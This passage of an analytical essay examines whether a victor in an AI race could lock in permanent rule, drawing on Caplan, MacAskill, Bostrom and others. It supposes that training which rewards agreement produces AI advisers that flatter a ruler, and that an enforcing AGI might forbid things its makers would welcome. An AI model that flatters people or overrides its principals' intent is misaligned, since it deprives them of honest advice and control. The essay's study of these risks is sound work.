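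A second cause of collapse is that soldiers and officials stop obeying. AI forces could remove this danger if they obeyed reliably, though anyone who found a way to change one robot's loyalty might be able to change the loyalty of all of them. Caplan worried more about officials who secretly lose faith in the regime and rise to the top. He thought cameras would seldom expose them but brain scans or genetic screening might. An AI official should be easier to examine than a human one because its developers can read every number inside it, but they can't yet reliably tell from those numbers what its goals are.

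Popular revolt has threatened such regimes less than one might expect. Communist rule was very secure during the worst famines, and after Stalin the Soviet government kept people afraid by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. Revolts succeed more easily when the army switches sides, as Romania's did in December 1989, and an obedient robot army would not switch. In the longer run, a ruler could choose what most new citizens wanted, because most of them would probably be AI systems. MacAskill points out that a dictator would not need to spy on subjects who had been designed to support him. The dictator would still have to deal with everyone born before such subjects were created.

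Foreign rivals put totalitarian rulers in a dilemma. If they let their officials deal with freer countries, the officials see that people there live better, and some lose faith in the regime. If they close the border, as North Korea and Communist Albania did, the country learns little from abroad and falls behind, until others can overthrow the regime at little risk. Caplan's worst case is a totalitarian world government, which would escape the dilemma because there would be no other country to envy or fall behind. A decisive winner could be in that position from the start. It would still have to prevent secession, since one prosperous breakaway country would bring the dilemma back.

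The last cause is declining competence. Skilled people retire or flee, and those who stay are afraid to report bad news. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Germany was about to invade in 1941, and Hitler declared war on the United States later that year. AI could preserve skills indefinitely, and an AI adviser has no career or family to protect. But if a ruler rewards agreement, training will produce AI advisers that agree with him.

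A world state might also choose to stagnate. Caplan observes that a rule against all change is easier to apply than a rule against only dangerous changes. But a government that stopped research would be less prepared for a new disease or an asteroid. MacAskill expects that people will eventually discover nearly everything there is to discover, after which no invention could upset the order. Until then, a ruler who wants security from natural disasters has to accept some risk from research.

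### From ten years to a million

A ruler doesn't need all of this technology at the start. MacAskill describes "lock-in escape velocity", in which a government that is secure for ten years uses that time to make itself secure for another twenty, then uses those twenty to secure another forty, and so on. Some of the means of control might first be introduced in response to a real emergency. For example, a government facing cheap biological weapons could put everyone under surveillance for good reasons and later use that surveillance against its opponents.

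It takes seventeen such stages to pass a million years. If each has a 90 percent chance of success, the chance of completing them all is 17 percent. But if the risk of failure starts at 10 percent and halves at every stage, the chance of getting through is about 81 percent, however many stages follow (own arithmetic). So the ruler has to keep getting better at holding power, fast enough that the risk in each stage falls even though the stages are getting longer.

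MacAskill thinks somebody will probably try, because rulers have so often tried to make their power or beliefs permanent. In the thirteenth century, Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 people, and by 1350 the sect had disappeared from Europe. A ruler who expected to live forever would also have a selfish reason to make the order permanent. MacAskill estimates that events this century will reduce the variance in how good the long-term future might be by about a third, mostly through events other than extinction or an AI takeover. He gives no calculation, so the figure is best read as a sign of how seriously he takes the possibility.

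### Reasons to doubt it

Some people who take lock-in seriously admit that the case for it is incomplete. In the Cold Takes post *Weak point in “most important century”*, Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this may be the most important century in history, calls his main treatment of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy".

Even perfect storage of a set of goals wouldn't settle what they require in new circumstances. MacAskill's comparison to calling up Madison's ghost illustrates this. In 1791 Madison told Congress that the constitution gave it no power to create a national bank, but Hamilton persuaded President Washington that it did. Twenty-five years later, as president, Madison signed the charter of a second national bank, so his ghost's answer would depend on which period of his life it came from. An AGI trained this decade and reloaded in a thousand years would face much stranger questions,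 and the systems it had to check might be far more capable than itself. Judging them by its old understanding might lead it to forbid things its makers would have welcomed, but it couldn't check them if it deferred to their judgment.

Technically Exists' *Singletons and universal inevitable threats* (2018) questions whether any ruler could prevent every threat to itself, as Bostrom's definition of a singleton requires. The post defines an inevitable threat as one that eliminates a ruler whatever the ruler does, though the ruler may be able to delay it. The universe running out of usable energy would presumably qualify. This is a fair objection to the word "permanent", but it offers little comfort to people living under the order, because even a dictatorship that fell after ten million years would have lasted more than a thousand times as long as any human institution.

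Distance is a more practical obstacle. A message to the nearest star beyond the sun takes more than four years, and one across the galaxy takes about 100,000, so a central government could not supervise distant settlements. It could send a copy of the enforcing AGI with each expedition, but then each settlement would depend on its own copy and could not get help quickly if that copy failed.

MacAskill thinks settled star systems might be so easy to defend that whoever claimed them first could keep them indefinitely. If he is right, a settlement that escaped the AGI's control could also hold out indefinitely against the centre. Easy defence would therefore make a division of territory permanent, but not one government's rule over all of it. Several powers could each hold their territory permanently without any of them having won.

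None of these objections rules out lock-in on Earth for a few thousand years, which would still matter to anyone who had lost the race.

### An order that prevents catastrophe

The best reason to want an order nobody can overturn is that a divided world may be unable to handle some dangers. Bostrom thinks a singleton could solve coordination problems that independent governments cannot. For example, it could end arms races and stop competition from rewarding whoever will sacrifice the most to get ahead.

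He made a more urgent version of the case in 2019 with the vulnerable world hypothesis. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but there may be a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He sets the threshold for devastation at the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half lasting over a decade (quoted in *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an essay about the hypothesis).

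Bostrom's example is a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Governments today can't watch everyone closely enough to stop people from using such a bomb, and no world authority can make every government try. People's motives also vary so much that somebody would eventually use one. Bostrom calls this combination of weak policing, no world authority and varied motives the semi-anarchic default condition. He argues that a civilisation that discovers a technology this dangerous, which he calls a black ball, will almost certainly be devastated unless it leaves that condition.

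Suppose a million people are able to cause a catastrophe and each has a one-in-a-million chance of trying in any year. The chance that at least one tries in the first year is about 63 percent. If the police stop 99 percent of attempts, the risk of a catastrophe falls to about 1 percent a year, but over a century it is still about 63 percent. To keep the risk at 1 percent over the whole century, the police would have to stop 99.99 percent of attempts (all percentages are own arithmetic).

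Bostrom considers what this might involve, including a device that everyone would have to wear, with cameras and microphones that AI would monitor. Critics have sometimes read this as a recommendation. A commenter on *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* replies that Bostrom calls mass surveillance necessary only if such a technology exists. Bostrom writes that the reason for surveillance and world governance grows stronger roughly in proportion to how likely the hypothesis is to be true, and he also discusses the dangers of both.

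The economist Robin Hanson doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), he also warns against relying too heavily on governance. We can't use the past to settle whether he is right about technology, because a civilisation that had drawn a "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, might not have survived.

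Even if the hypothesis is true, it doesn't justify a victor's permanent rule. It requires the dangerous technology to be policed in every country, which countries could do under a treaty with inspections. A single victor would have the advantage that no government could refuse to be policed. But a police force with power over one technology doesn't need power over taxes, speech or elections, and it may not need to last forever, since people may find a defence against the technology. Bostrom's paper also covers technologies that give an advantage to whichever state strikes first. The race for a decisive lead in AI looks similar, so trying to win it could cause the kind of catastrophe that a singleton is supposed to prevent.

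### An order that nobody can correct

Caplan thinks the cure could be worse than the disease. He fears that exaggerated warnings of disaster will persuade people to accept a world government, which may then become totalitarian with no freer country left to undermine it. He put numbers on this in 2008, for a totalitarian world government that arises within a thousand years and then lasts at least a thousand more:

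| Condition | Caplan's probability |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| The number of countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |
| Genetic screening for personality becomes cheap, and parents control it | 3% |
| The same technology, with extensive government regulation | 10% |

Caplan admits that these are guesses. His 25 percent also rests on his belief that any world government would begin democratically, because he considered it "highly implausible" that the first country to make a breakthrough in AI could keep it to itself long enough to subdue the others. MacAskill, by contrast, expects that even a small lead could become decisive. If MacAskill is right, Caplan's figure is probably too low for a world government that began with a victory in the AI race, because its subjects would never have consented to it and its founder would already have shown that it was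 willing to coerce them.

Permanent rule would be dangerous even under well-meaning rulers, because they share the errors of their time. If the strongest states of 1750 had been able to lock in their laws, slavery would still be legal. MacAskill mentions Max Planck's view that a new scientific idea tends to win when its opponents die, and suggests that moral progress may work similarly. If the people in power never died, or chose what their descendants believed, the world might stop improving even without a dictator. He expects a dictatorship to be worse, because a dictator never has to listen to opposing arguments, and people who fight their way to absolute power are more likely than others to be sadistic or psychopathic.

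The political scientist Daniel Deudney offers an alternative to both a divided world and a single ruler. In *Bounding Power* (2007), he argues that people have reason to fear violence both from one another, when no authority governs them, and from any authority that does. Republics guard against both dangers by dividing power so that each part can restrain the others. His main example is the early United States, where the states gave up the right to make war on one another but kept their own militias, and the federal government had few soldiers. He calls this arrangement "negarchy" and thinks nuclear weapons make something like it necessary for the whole world.

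The idea is attractive because it lets us take the vulnerable world argument seriously without concluding that someone has to win. But the American version broke down in 1861, when the states began one of the century's bloodiest wars, over slavery. It also depended on each part being strong enough to resist the others. The losers would not be that strong after a decisive win in AI, so these restraints, too, would have to be in place before anyone won.

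### A permanent ruler or permanent rules

Finnveden and colleagues say lock-in happens when an event greatly narrows the range of likely long-run outcomes, even if the world keeps changing afterwards. *What is lock-in?* reports that Riedel's own earlier definition was narrower and required an AGI singleton whose values stay the same. The broader definition covers both an immortal dictator and a constitution that guarantees elections forever.

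Lawmakers have already tried to make some rules permanent. Germany's 1949 constitution forbids any amendment that would abolish democracy or the protection of human dignity. Its drafters had seen the Nazis use legal powers to destroy the previous republic, so they made permanent the conditions for changing everything else. The American constitution protected something much worse, the import of slaves, but only for a limited time. Until 1808, no amendment could let Congress ban it. Congress banned it as soon as that date came. Without an expiry date, no amendment could ever have given Congress the power to do so.

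An enforcing AGI could protect rules of either kind. It could prevent coups and secret armies, leave all other decisions to voters, and give up its powers after fifty years unless voters renewed them. The losers of an AI race might want some of these rules to be as permanent as possible, because an AGI that protected their territory or their votes forever would solve the commitment problem.

Such an AGI would need a good deal of judgement. To protect free elections, it would have to tell persuasion from manipulation, perhaps in a world where some speakers were far more intelligent than their listeners. It would also have to know who could vote. If AI systems counted as citizens, a party with enough computers could create a billion supporters before an election and amend the constitution however it liked. The founders could prevent this by fixing the electorate in advance, but they would then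 decide for all later generations which kinds of minds deserve a vote.
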